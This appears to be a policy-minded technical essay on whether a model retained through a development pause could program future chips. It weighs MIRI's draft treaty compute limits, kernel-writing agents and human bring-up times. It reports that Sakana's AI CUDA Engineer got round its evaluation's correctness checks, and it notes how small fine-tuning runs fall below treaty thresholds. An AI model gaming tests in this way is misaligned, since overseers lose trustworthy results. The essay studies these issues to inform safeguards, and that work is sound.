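Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, two to process the text and four to work out and apply the corrections. For a model with 100 billion active weights and a billion tokens of new documentation, that comes to

$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 6 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. More thorough updates cost more. The last row of the table assumes that the model makes 100 attempts at each of 6,000 tasks, at 100,000 tokens an attempt, and then trains on all of them.

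| Update | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over the documentation | 1 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| One pass, with as much old data mixed in | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Twenty passes over the documentation | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Practice by reinforcement learning | 60 billion | 4.8 × 10²² |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, proposes limits on further training of existing models in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its draft treaty bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The limit is lower for models that predate the treaty, because any further training of them counts as "post-training", which the draft bans above 10²³ operations. Between 10²² and 10²³, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only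 approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10²², it needs no permission.

A single pass over the documentation uses 6% of the 10²² operations that would require permission. An owner could make one pass a year for 16 years before the total reached that threshold, and the draft's definition of a training run does not mention adding separate runs together. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations by the draft's estimate, so one pass would take about ten and a half hours. Memory might be a tighter constraint than time. The chips hold 1,280 gigabytes in total, and full fine-tuning of 100 billion weights takes about 1,600, so the owner would need LoRA or some other way of saving memory.

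Such limits are therefore unlikely to keep retained models out of date. A threshold low enough to cover a single pass would also cover a lot of harmless fine-tuning, and inspectors could hardly enforce it against a run that 16 chips can finish overnight. The other three methods don't change the weights, so limits on training don't apply to them. When estimating breakout time, it would be safer to assume that a retained model has access to every document its owner holds.

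The limits would restrict how much a model could practise on new chips. The reinforcement learning in the table would need permission, and a little over twice that amount would be illegal. Drafters would have to decide whether they want this restriction. A company might have a good reason to let its model practise, such as serving customers more cheaply, but the same practice would help with a restart. The draft lets its technical body grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, so the question could come up case by case.

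### When the documentation is secret, thin or missing

If a chip maker keeps its manuals confidential, a company restarting lawfully could sign an agreement to see them, while a secret project would have to steal them or do without. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could examine all the data for any fine-tuning run above 10²² FLOP, including any confidential manuals, so a company might prefer to keep the manuals in a document store and never train on them.

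Some chips have little public material for a model to draw on. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) notes that AscendC, the language for programming Huawei's accelerators, appears only sparsely in public data. *AscendCraft* (2026) got round this by having a model write each kernel in a simpler language and then translate it into AscendC under guidance. This produced correct kernels for 90.4% of 52 operations, compared with 13.0% when Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, wrote AscendC directly. But somebody had to know the chip well enough to design the simpler language, and the correct kernels weren't always fast. For two of the seven types of operation, none of them reached 80% of the reference speed. Methods developed for a well-documented chip may not work on a poorly documented one. According to *Beyond Scaling*, an agent system built for Nvidia's chips passed at most 14.7% of the tests on Huawei's and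 did not complete any operation.

If nobody has written anything about a new chip, the model has to learn by experiment. *AscendOptimizer* (2026) describes an agent that fills gaps in its knowledge of Huawei's chips by running variants of a kernel and recording the results. Its developers avoided fine-tuning because it would have required many examples of code paired with measured speeds, which new hardware lacks. *AccelOpt* (2025) reports similar success on Amazon's Trainium chips without any expert advice on optimisation. Both systems improved kernels for chips that already had a working compiler. An agent that didn't even know which instructions a chip accepts would find it much harder to start. Models are also weak at inferring rules from data, solving only 11.8% of such tasks on average in the tests by Dou and colleagues. However, those tasks supplied fixed data, while an agent with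 a chip can choose its next experiment.

Engineers can learn little about a cluster of 50,000 chips from experiments on a few, because the large cluster's problems come from congested links and rare faults. Staff who run large clusters during the pause will learn about some of these problems from serving existing models, and their logs would be worth keeping. The owner of a retained model could also have it adapt a small training program to each new chip as it comes out, and save the code, tests and notes. Training runs below 10²² operations would need no permission under MIRI's draft, but they would be too small to show how new hardware behaves when tens of thousands of chips train one model for months.

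## How well models program chips that are new to them

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's work getting its software to run on AMD's MI355X chip. Tom Brown said at AMD's July 2026 conference that one engineer did this over a weekend with Claude, but he did not say how fast Anthropic's leading model ran on the chip at first or by the end. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said at the same conference that she had asked whether her staff were helping the engineer, and that Anthropic had said it needed no help (*Advancing AI 2026*). Shan and colleagues credit the work to Brown himself. They add that he used a Claude command called `/goal` and that the software was the internal stack Anthropic uses to run Claude.

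Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get one job running at a usable speed, compared with 6 to 12 months by traditional methods. According to Sina, the model ported or wrote nearly all the kernel code with little human intervention.

According to a note in Anthropic's November presentation to investors, the claim covers only prompt processing for one Anthropic model, not training, the rest of the work of running a model, or many possible optimisations. The 6 to 12 months seems to cover all the work of adopting a new chip platform, which Sina says usually takes dozens of engineers. Dividing 12 months by three days gives a speed-up of about 120 times, but the two figures probably don't measure the same amount of work.

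In prompt processing, a model works through all the tokens of a request together before it writes its first word. This is mostly large matrix multiplication and resembles the forward pass, the first part of a training step, which accounts for about two of training's six operations per weight and token. Anthropic's result doesn't cover the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and accounts for the other four. It also doesn't cover updating the weights or moving data between thousands of chips.

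The MI355X was probably not new to the model, either. AMD unveiled the chip in June 2025, nine months before the first news of a Mythos model, which came out after a data leak in March 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The training data may well have included the chip's manuals. Even if the data ended too early for that, they would have included code for the similar MI300X, and Claude could have read AMD's open-source compiler and kernels during the weekend.

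Claude may also have had tools that AMD wrote for agents. Daily News' *Claude Autonomously Ports AI Workloads to AMD MI355X GPUs, Bypassing CUDA Moat* names two, AMD Skills and Hyperloom, which help an agent measure a starting speed, find bottlenecks and generate kernels. Daily News is a news aggregator, so this detail is unreliable, but it is compatible with Su's account, since Anthropic could have used public tools without help from AMD's staff. If it is right, Claude had the sort of guidance that greatly raised scores in Google's and Vercel's tests. Su clearly thinks prior knowledge helps, as she told Brown that AMD would serve its market better with leading models "really familiar with the AMD architecture".

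The MI355X case is good evidence that a strong model can do months of kernel work in days on a chip that is new to the model's owner, but weak evidence about chips that are new to the model itself. According to AMD's announcement of the partnership, Anthropic was already using the chip by July, which suggests the result was more than a demonstration.

### How feedback makes up for missing knowledge

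Most systems that write kernels, whatever their names, go round the same loop.

1. The model writes a version of the kernel, working from the task, any documentation and perhaps a similar kernel.
2. The compiler translates it, or rejects it and reports an error, such as an unknown instruction or a wrong argument.
3. A test program runs the kernel and compares its results with those of a slower version that people trust.
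4. A profiler measures how long the kernel took and where the chip spent its time, for instance waiting for memory.
5. The model revises the kernel in the light of all this, keeps the best version so far, and starts again.

AMD's *GEAK V3* describes a fuller version of the loop for AMD chips. The system plans the work, looks for existing tests in the code it has to improve, handles kernels spread over several files, and keeps a record of earlier attempts. It also has a database of expert knowledge, evidently because AMD found that feedback works better with some knowledge to start from.

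A small calculation shows how much the loop can replace. Suppose that a kernel depends on $k$ details of the chip, such as the name of an instruction or the order of its arguments, and that the model guesses each one correctly with probability $q$. Without feedback, errors compound as they do with library calls, and a kernel with ten such details at even odds is right only 1 time in 1,024. Now suppose that the compiler points out the first wrong detail each time, and that the model tries again until it gets that one right. The expected number of attempts is then

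$$1 + k\,\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which comes to 11.

If the model's knowledge is so out of date that it guesses correctly only one time in ten, its chance of writing a working kernel unaided is one in ten billion. With the loop, it needs 91 attempts, which take an hour and a half at a minute each. This is the best argument for treating staleness as a minor problem, because the loop makes up for the missing knowledge in a modest amount of time.

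The argument fails when $q$ is zero. A model that has never encountered an instruction, and has no manual that lists it, won't guess it, and an error showing that the old instruction doesn't exist won't reveal the new one. Documentation matters mainly because it raises $q$ above zero. The compiler's source code can do the same, so AMD's open software may matter as much as Claude's skill in the MI355X case.

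The calculation also assumes that every mistake shows up. Mistakes in names and arguments mostly do, but a poor choice of method compiles, passes its tests and runs slowly. The profiler gives a hint, and the model can calculate how much faster the kernel could run. For example, a kernel that adds two arrays of four billion 16-bit numbers has to read 16 gigabytes and write 8. The MI355X moves 8 terabytes a second, so no program can finish in under 3 milliseconds. If the kernel takes 30, the model can work out that it is running at a tenth of the roofline, the fastest speed the hardware allows, although it may not be able to identify the cause. A model can do this for any future chip if it has the data sheet.

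*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 250 tasks, each of which was to replace a piece of PyTorch code with a faster kernel for an Nvidia chip. On first attempts, the best models beat PyTorch in fewer than one task in five. When DeepSeek-R1 could see compiler errors, test results and profiler output over ten rounds, its share of kernels that were both correct and faster than PyTorch rose from 36% to 72% on the middle level of difficulty. On the hardest level, where the tasks were whole model architectures, it rose from 2% to 18%.

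Ouyang and colleagues also put the chip's specifications in the context, but this helped much less. The models seldom used the specifications well, and when they did try the chip's special matrix instructions, the code mostly failed to compile. This resembles the finding that giving a model a library's version number barely helps. A specification lists what the chip can do but doesn't show how to write code for it, so worked examples are probably the better thing to keep.

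Feedback also has to be accurate, because a model rewarded for speed is likely to exploit flaws in the timing or the tests. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made kernels 10 to 100 times as fast, but soon had to acknowledge that the system had found a way around the checks. An engineer who knows a chip well would immediately suspect a hundredfold gain, but a smaller false gain on a new chip could go unnoticed for quite a while because nobody is sure what speed to expect. Comparing the result with the roofline would catch speeds the chip cannot physically reach.

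### Faster than what?

Some published results on kernels describe agents that beat expert code, while others describe agents that hardly use the chip. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from comparing the kernels with different baselines.

A speedup depends partly on how slow the original code was. In the example above, a kernel that takes 30 milliseconds and replaces one that took 90 is three times as fast, but it still runs at 10% of the roofline. Shan and colleagues give a real example, in which fixes to AMD's software made one large Chinese model up to 18 times as responsive on AMD hardware in under 30 days. The gain was that large mostly because the software had been very bad. AMD's own write-up of its tuned kernels reports an advantage of roughly 1.08 to 1.2 times over the normal settings of the serving software.

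Results are worse on the stricter measure, the share of the roofline reached. In Atrex-Bench, a benchmark from July 2026, none of six agents got beyond about 10%. This is a reason to doubt that an agent could bring up a training run unaided. But the low scores don't by themselves show that the agents lacked knowledge of the chip, because an agent can also fall short on a familiar chip if the operation is difficult or the agent stops too early.

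*AccelOpt*, which worked on Amazon's Trainium chips, scored far higher on a similar measure. Its kernels reached on average 61% of peak throughput on the first Trainium, up from 49%, and 59% on the second, up from 45%. The system started with working kernels, and improving those is useful but is a different job from writing the first version. Trainium has much less public code than Nvidia's chips, so the result does show that the loop can find improvements even when the model has seen little code for a chip.

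Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also improved an existing kernel, a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini on Google's TPUs. It searched for better ways to divide up the multiplication and made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Here, too, Google's engineers had already made the kernel run, and Google knew its own chip. The 1% comes from a real training run and suggests that one excellent kernel may account for only a small part of such a run.

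| | Chip | What existed at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, MI355X | New to Anthropic, probably known to Claude | Open compiler and kernels | One model's prompt processing at usable speed in about 3 days |
| *KernelBench* | Familiar Nvidia chip | Working PyTorch code | Best models beat PyTorch in under 20% of tasks at the first attempt |
| *AccelOpt* | Trainium, little public code | Kernels at 45 to 49% of peak | 59 to 61% of peak |
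| *AlphaEvolve* | TPU, known to Google | A tuned kernel | 23% faster |

Human guidance explains some of the remaining spread in results. In Baidu's entry to a kernel-writing contest on Blackwell chips, agents guided by people beat agents that worked alone. Shan and colleagues likewise describe staff nudging their agents towards a fix. Telling an agent that the bottleneck is copying data, not arithmetic, may save it hours, but headline figures rarely show that it had this help. A company restarting after a pause could give a retained model such guidance if it still employed people who knew the hardware, but a small secret project might not have them.

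The age of the models tested also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a group that tests AI systems, found Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR can measure. On a test in which a model rewrites a program, runs it and times it, the speed-up achieved by Anthropic's models rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. *KernelBench*'s first-attempt scores date from early 2025 and come from models older than those in either result. A laboratory that starts a pause now would keep something close to the newer models, so those scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do with a weekend and a rack of servers.

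Some of that improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar hardware, since a model could get better at speeding up ordinary programs by knowing more about ordinary processors. But being able to work on a task for 16 hours without giving up or losing track of it would help on any chip.

### Chips with unpublished manuals

Meta's in-house accelerators, called MTIA, are the best natural test of how models handle an unseen chip, because Meta keeps most of the documentation inside the company. An outside developer's model can't have learned to program them from public text, whatever its cutoff date. Its position is quite close to that of a retained model facing a chip from after the pause, so the MTIA results deserve more weight than the MI355X example.

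*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system Meta built to write kernels. The system searches for a good kernel by keeping many candidate versions, developing the promising ones further, and testing each result. It also looks up relevant passages in stored documents about the target chip and adds them to the model's context. Meta tested the system on 160 basic PyTorch operations on each of three kinds of hardware, from Nvidia, AMD and Meta, and it produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations. Meta reports that the system cut development time from weeks to hours.

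A second Meta system, described in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), aimed for coverage rather than speed. It used open models, a compiler, and a checker that rejects forbidden code to produce working MTIA kernels for 481 PyTorch operations, and the kernels passed over 20,000 tests. The system can also run on a simulator of a chip that does not exist yet. This would be useful during a pause, because a retained model could start writing software for new chips before they were made.

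These strong results weaken the claim that a model can't program a chip it has never seen, but two features of the set-up made the task easier.

The models wrote their MTIA kernels in Triton, a language they knew well from public code for other chips. Meta's engineers had already built a compiler that translates Triton for MTIA, and it handled much of what is specific to the chip. The gain from using a simpler intermediate language on Huawei's accelerators suggests how much this kind of support matters. How well a retained model could program a future chip therefore depends a good deal on whether somebody keeps a compiler for today's languages up to date.

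The models also had Meta's documents. Without them, the models could still guess well at the parts of a kernel that are ordinary Triton and use compiler errors to fix their mistakes. They would have no basis for guessing at features that exist only on MTIA, and would have to work around them or leave them unused. I expect they would write correct but slow kernels for simple operations and fail on operations that need the chip's special features, though only running the same system without the documents could show how large each group is.

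Writing correct kernels is also easier than writing fast ones. Most of PyTorch's basic operations are simple, and many take up a negligible part of a training run. Restarting training requires all of them to work but perhaps only a dozen to be fast. So agents' current performance can fairly be described both as 480 correct kernels out of 480 and as 10% of the roofline.

### A clean test of an unseen chip

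None of these cases isolates the effect of a knowledge cutoff. A good test would first have to confirm that the model knows nothing about the chip, and a release date after its cutoff is not enough to show this. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues found a precompiled kernel for the MI455X in AMD's public kernel library, although Fierce Network reported that shipments would begin only at the end of the third quarter. They also found the chip's number formats in AMD's public compiler code. AMD had announced the rack system built around the chip a year earlier. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 could therefore have learned quite a lot about the chip before any customer owned one.

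Testers could check for this by asking the model, with no documents, to name the chip's instructions and their arguments. Or they could simulate a chip with an invented instruction set, which no model will have seen, and choose how much it differs from existing chips. They could start by changing only the names, then change the memory sizes, and then change how the work is organised. The change from Hopper to Blackwell was of this last kind. A simulator runs slowly and captures timing imperfectly, so the final stage would need real hardware.

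The harder problem is separating staleness from everything else that makes a new chip difficult. New chips come with immature compilers and few examples, and anybody would do worse on them at first. The test needs two models of similar general ability, a retained model $R$ and a newer model $N$ whose training data cover the new chip. It also needs an old chip that both know. If $s$ is the average share of the roofline that a model's kernels reach, the cost of staleness is

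$$D = (s_{R,\text{old}} - s_{R,\text{new}}) - (s_{N,\text{old}} - s_{N,\text{new}}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the retained model scores 60% on the old chip and 35% on the new one, while the newer model scores 62% and 52%. The retained model drops 25 points. The newer model drops 10 even though the chip is not new to it, so only 15 of the 25 points are due to staleness. Without the newer model for comparison, researchers would attribute all 25 to staleness.

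Finding such a pair is hard, since models released two years apart differ in much more than their cutoffs. A laboratory could make one by fine-tuning one copy of a model on material about the new chip and another on the same quantity of unrelated technical text, then giving both copies the same task. That would reproduce only the knowledge that fine-tuning can add, which the earlier results on training with raw manuals suggest may be small. Leaving a chip out of the pretraining data would give a cleaner comparison but cost much more.

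The test should also vary which documents the model gets. It could have four versions: no documents, the data sheet, the full manuals, and the manuals with worked examples. The testers could then see which material helps, and whoever keeps the archive during a pause would learn what to put in it. The testers should also record every hint an engineer gives, and at least one version of the test should allow no hints.

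I would score models mainly on how long they take to write a fast kernel. If a newer model reaches 50% of the roofline in one day and a retained model takes four, the retained model's owner loses three days. If the retained model never reaches it, the owner's whole training run is slower. A single score at a fixed time can't distinguish these cases, so the test should record the best kernel at intervals over several weeks, along with the number of chip-hours the agent used. The correctness tests should stay hidden from the agent and run on a machine it can't change, because Sakana found that its kernel-writing system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid some correctness checks.

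A kernel test would still leave out much of training. The natural next step is to have the agent port a complete small training program, including the backward pass, and compare the error at every stage with a trusted run on older chips. Some numerical faults appear only after thousands of steps, and one that makes each update very slightly wrong could pass every test of a single kernel.

### From one machine to a cluster

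No agent appears to have brought up a large training cluster by itself. The MI355X case involved one rack, and most of the other results concern a single chip. Scaling up to tens of thousands of chips is a bigger step than moving to a new type of chip, mainly because the loop that works well for kernels becomes slow and expensive.

A kernel can be tested in a minute on one chip. An hour's test on 10,000 chips uses as much hardware time as 600,000 of those tests. An agent that needs 91 attempts to find ten details would not get many attempts at that scale, so a model's existing knowledge of how clusters fail matters more for large cluster tests than its knowledge of a chip's instructions.

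Congestion is one problem that experiments on a few chips can't reveal. According to Shan and colleagues, training traffic consists of a few very large flows of data, which older networks assign to fixed paths. Several flows may land on the same path and slow each other down while the rest of the network sits idle. The design they discuss for 131,000 of AMD's MI455X chips has 6,144 network switches. AMD's newer network card spreads each flow over many paths, steers around congestion and handles packets that arrive out of order. An agent with one rack might be able to practise on a network simulator, if somebody had checked the simulator against a real cluster.

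Part of the work is physical. Each of AMD's new racks needs more than 550 retimers, chips that restore a weakening signal between the accelerators and the switches, and Shan and colleagues expect tuning them to be a tedious part of getting a rack running. Software can adjust settings, but a person has to replace bad cables. Agents might shorten that job by working out from error logs which cables to replace.

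AMD's record in 2026 shows how little AI agents help when there aren't enough machines to test on. The company wanted nightly automated tests of two popular serving programs running on its MI455X chip by its July conference, but missed that date. It moved the target to October, though its engineers hoped to finish in August or September. Shan and colleagues blame a shortage of stable test clusters, which is worst for work that spans many machines. AMD knows the chip better than anyone and uses agents heavily, so a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

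Anthropic plans to install the first gigawatt of AMD's MI450-series chips, the family that includes the MI455X, in the first half of 2027, and the two companies intend to use Claude to tune the software. That will be a much better test than the weekend with the MI355X, because the chip differs much more from its predecessor and there will be enough racks for network faults to appear. If Anthropic trains a large model on them and reports how much of the work its engineers had to do, that will provide some direct evidence about clusters. Even then, Claude will have had a year of public announcements and open code to learn from, which a model kept through a ten-year pause would not have.

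## How long human engineers take to master new hardware

If a retained model took two months to get good speed out of a new chip, we could attribute the delay to its age only if human engineers needed less time. Few people have measured how long engineers take. The longest record is for FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel that Tri Dao and various colleagues have developed over three generations of Nvidia chips.

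### FlashAttention from the A100 to the B200

A plain attention program scores every token against every other, writes the grid of scores to the chip's main memory, and reads it back to turn the scores into weights. FlashAttention works through the grid in blocks that fit in fast memory, so it never writes out the full grid. This approach suits any accelerator with a small fast memory and a large slow one, but its speed depends on how well the program is tuned to the chip.

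| Version | Chip | First shipments | Kernel released | Months between | Best utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A100 | May 2020 | May 2022 | 24 | 25 to 40% |
| 2 | A100 | May 2020 | July 2023 | 38 | 50 to 73% |
| 2 | H100 | October 2022 | July 2023 | 9 | 35% |
| 3 | H100 | October 2022 | July 2024 | 21 | 75% |
| 4 | B200 | December 2024 | about July 2025 (code), March 2026 (paper) | 7 and 15 | 71% |

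NVIDIA (2020) announced that the A100 was already shipping, and *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) gives the utilisation figures for that chip. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, put the first H100 systems in October 2022 and the faster version of the chip later that year. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) gives the H100 figures. TechTarget dates Blackwell's release to early December 2024, and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports the B200 result. The same team's blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*, dates the first public code to eight months earlier.

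The gaps for the A100 are long mostly because the method itself arrived late, so the H100 and B200 are better evidence of how long it takes to learn a chip. Version 2 also shows that human experts' code can go out of date. It was written for the A100, where it reached up to 73% of peak, but it reached only 35% on the H100, where good matrix-multiplication kernels reached 80 to 90%. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to its use of Ampere's matrix instructions. It also ran its steps in sequence, whereas the H100 can copy data, multiply matrices and do other arithmetic at the same time. Version 3 could not run on the B200 because Blackwell lacks Hopper's `wgmma` instruction.

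Zadouri and colleagues began with a calculation that shows how the B200 differs. Take a block of $M \times N$ scores, computed from vectors of length $d$. The two matrix multiplications need $4MNd$ operations, and turning scores into weights needs $MN$ exponentials. If a processor does $R$ matrix operations and 16 exponentials per clock cycle, the ratio of the two times is

$$\frac{T_{\text{exp}}}{T_{\text{matrix}}} = \frac{MN/16}{4MNd/R} = \frac{R}{64\,d}.$$

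On Hopper, $R$ is 4,096, so with the common vector length of 128, the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. Blackwell doubles $R$ but leaves the exponential unit unchanged, so the two take the same amount of time. Programmers who had spent years keeping the Tensor Cores busy now had to account for the exponentials as well.

A retained model could do this calculation from a data sheet, but finding a good response to the result is harder. Zadouri and colleagues computed some of the exponentials with a polynomial, on arithmetic units that would otherwise have been idle. They also skipped corrections that were too small to matter and gave the rest to a separate group of threads. For the backward pass, where traffic to shared memory is the bottleneck, they made two processors share one multiplication so that each loads only half of one input.

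Version 4 reuses some older ideas. Like version 3, it alternates between two blocks, computing exponentials for one while multiplying matrices for the other. It also starts the longest jobs first, a scheduling rule that R. L. Graham analysed in 1969. This improved performance by 4 to 14% on an H200, a later Hopper chip, depending on the type of attention. A model with a 2026 cutoff would know both ideas, even if someone used it years later.

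### What the lag measures

The gap between a chip's first shipments and a finished kernel probably overstates how long the experts worked, since they may have started late and had other projects. But a typical engineering team would have taken longer than they did, because these experts were among the best in the world at this job and had help from Nvidia. The version 3 and version 4 papers both have Nvidia employees among their authors, and Zadouri and colleagues thank three Nvidia teams for "constant discussions".

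Nvidia's own staff were quicker. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network kernels, had fast attention for Blackwell early on. FlashAttention-4 was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast in the forward pass as one version of cuDNN. That ratio would put that version at roughly 55 to 65% of the chip's peak speed. Nvidia has since adopted many of the new techniques and caught up. People with inside knowledge of a chip can evidently get most of its speed well before outsiders publish ways to get more.

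Engineers were still learning to use the B200 after the FlashAttention-4 paper came out. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on the B200, almost two years after the chip's release. The forward pass ran 13% faster for ordinary attention but 1.5% slower for the version language models use, in which each token attends only to earlier tokens. This record suggests that leading experts need roughly half a year to write a good first version for a very different chip and one to two years to approach the chip's limits.

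AI tools make later figures harder to interpret. The acknowledgments in FlashAttention-4 mention no AI tools, but by September 2026 *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) had disclosed that such tools helped write the code, run the experiments and analyse the data. *AVO* (2026) applies AI agents to attention kernels on Blackwell, and says that improving FlashAttention-4 further requires "deep hardware expertise" and much repetitive debugging. Bring-up times for chips released from now on will mostly measure how quickly engineers work with AI models, so a purely human baseline will have to rely on records from about 2025 and earlier.

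### Fourteen days for the MI355X

Engineers at Modular, a company that sells software for running AI models on different makes of chip, took much less time. Sharpe, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355*, report that the engineers first logged in to an MI355X on September 1, 2025 and had a demonstration ready for September 16. Two engineers did the work, and one took a holiday during that time. By the end, Modular's software ran some models up to 2.2 times as fast as AMD's own version of vLLM, a popular program for serving AI models.

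Their matrix multiplication started at 77% of the speed of AMD's best library and was 3% faster than the library later the same day, at least for one large square matrix. They did this by adjusting parameters in about 500 lines of code. They spent the rest of the first week on other matrix shapes, automatic benchmarks and a badly configured machine.

Two weeks is a fair figure for adapting software that was built to be adapted. Modular had already spent several years on the software, and says that 99.9% of the code doesn't depend on the chip. Before they had any hardware, the engineers had also checked the instructions their compiler produced. Tracy Sharpe and colleagues were experienced; Sharpe had spent over 25 years at Microsoft and worked on the operating systems of three Xbox consoles. The MI355X also differs from its predecessor mostly in sizes, so this was an easy generation to learn.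 The work covered only running finished models. In its post, Modular credits the design of the software and doesn't mention AI tools.

Anthropic took a weekend with Claude on the same chip. That seems less extraordinary given that Modular needed about three engineer-weeks, although the two companies started with different software.

Other teams were still finding large gains on the MI355X long after its launch. In SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, peak output per chip on one Chinese model rose 7.7-fold in 25 days in March 2026, mostly because of one code change. AMD had a fast attention kernel that accepted 16 attention heads (parallel parts of the calculation) per chip. Spreading the model over eight chips left each with eight heads, so the serving program used a slow general-purpose kernel without warning. The code change padded the eight heads to 16 so that the fast kernel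 could run.

SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports that performance on another Chinese model rose by a factor of 3.9 to 19 from February to May 2026, depending on how quickly each user needs a reply. The 19-fold figure is inflated because the February software could barely run at the reply speed used for that comparison. SemiAnalysis credits the main code changes to two AMD engineers. Even at the company that designed the chip, engineers were still finding gains this large when the hardware was about a year old. A retained model that got a correct but slow program running in its first week would be starting out much as human engineers do.

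### What engineers learn only on a cluster

Training is harder to move to a new chip than serving. In training, all the chips have to work in step and exchange results constantly, and the software needs a backward pass and an optimiser, the part that updates the weights. Meta has used AMD chips to serve models since 2024 and now also trains on them. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public account of this work. It describes how Meta brought AMD's MI350X, a lower-power relative of the MI355X, to the same average training speed as Nvidia's B200 on ten production models.

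The paper has 58 authors, from Meta and AMD. Zhang and colleagues don't say how long the work took, but AMD unveiled this family of chips in June 2025, 16 months before the paper. The models recommend posts and advertisements. Meta runs tens of thousands of the chips in total, but 99% of the training jobs use 128 or fewer. Zhang and colleagues say Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 of the chips, still many times fewer than a frontier run would use, but they leave the details for later.

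AMD's library for exchanging data between chips started at half the speed of Nvidia's, and the engineers brought it to within 10 to 15%. One cause of the slowness was a fast message format built from 128-byte pieces. AMD's chips handle memory in 64-byte lines, so they split each piece in two, and a new 64-byte format doubled the speed of two common operations. An engineer could find that fault on a few chips, but other losses appear only when data travels between machines. When each chip sends data to all the others in large messages, AMD's chips reached 99.6% of the theoretical bandwidth within one machine of eight chips, but only 87 to 94% across groups of 16 to 128.

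Reliability faults are even harder to see on a small scale. The worst is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number and keeps running. If this happened once in every million hours of chip time, a team with 50,000 chips would meet it every 20 hours. A team with one eight-chip machine would meet it about once in 14 years, too rarely to learn from practice how to deal with it.

Meta looks for these faults by repeating a training step and comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from the results. If the checksums differ, all the chips in the suspect machine run the same calculation, and software removes the machine if one chip's result differs from the rest. Running the same check on machines before they join the cluster catches more than twice as many of these faults as AMD's own test. Meta's rate of failed training runs on AMD chips has more than halved from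 its peak and is approaching the rate on its Nvidia chips, but it is still higher.

Repeating a step to check for faults works only if a healthy chip gives exactly the same answer twice, and fast kernels often don't. FlashAttention-4's normal backward pass adds up partial results in whatever order the processors finish. A different order can give a slightly different total because computers round after each addition. FlashAttention-4 also has a debugging mode with a fixed order, which reduces the backward pass's speed by between a tenth and a quarter, according to its developers' two accounts. Engineers therefore have to decide how much speed to give up to make faults easier to find.

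Slight numerical errors take even longer to find. Meta looked for them by training tens of models on both makes of chip, and the models' final errors agreed to within 0.3%. That test needs a trusted system for comparison, so restarting training would probably require keeping some chips from before the pause.

### Why feedback from a cluster is slow and costly

AMD describes a smaller training project for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-weight model released in April 2026. On 32 MI355X chips, its engineers raised the speed from 439.5 to 1,378.8 trillion operations a second per chip. Zhang and colleagues list a peak of 2,500 for 16-bit arithmetic, so utilisation rose from about 18% to 55%. Merging many small operations into larger kernels doubled the speed. After several more kernel improvements, the last 18% came from dividing the model's layers differently among the machines and storing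 more intermediate results instead of recalculating them.

The engineers could not have made that last change first, because the chips lacked the memory until better kernels freed some. They retuned these settings by hand throughout the project, since each new kernel changed the bottleneck, and are now building an automatic tuner. An agent could take over much of this search, but it would need the whole cluster for each test.

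AMD's speed tests lasted ten training steps, or about a minute and a half. They used a different optimiser from DeepSeek's, artificially balanced the work among chips, and left one part of the attention mechanism untrained. This setup is enough to measure speed, but not to show that a full training run would produce a good model.

If a numerical fault shows up only after 5,000 steps of 8.5 seconds each, testing each fix takes nearly 12 hours. On 10,000 MI355X chips, each test costs about $175,000, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.48 an hour to own and run one chip. By comparison, a one-minute test of a kernel on one chip costs about two and a half cents. Engineers on large clusters therefore try to reproduce a fault on fewer chips, and much of their skill is in guessing which faults will still appear there.

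### How people and models compare

| | Human engineers | Retained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of learning | Manuals, code, colleagues, the chip maker's staff | Training data up to the cutoff, and whatever its owner supplies |
| Speed on a new chip | Two weeks with adaptable software; 7 to 21 months for a leading attention kernel | Hours to days for many kernels or one machine; no public result for a cluster |
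| Retention | Years, with some forgetting; lost when people leave | Weights never fade; new lessons last only in notes or through fine-tuning |
| Judgment | Better at open-ended work that nobody can score automatically | Very good at choosing experiments; poor at rating its own work |
| Copies | A few specialists for each system | As many as the available chips allow, with the same blind spots |

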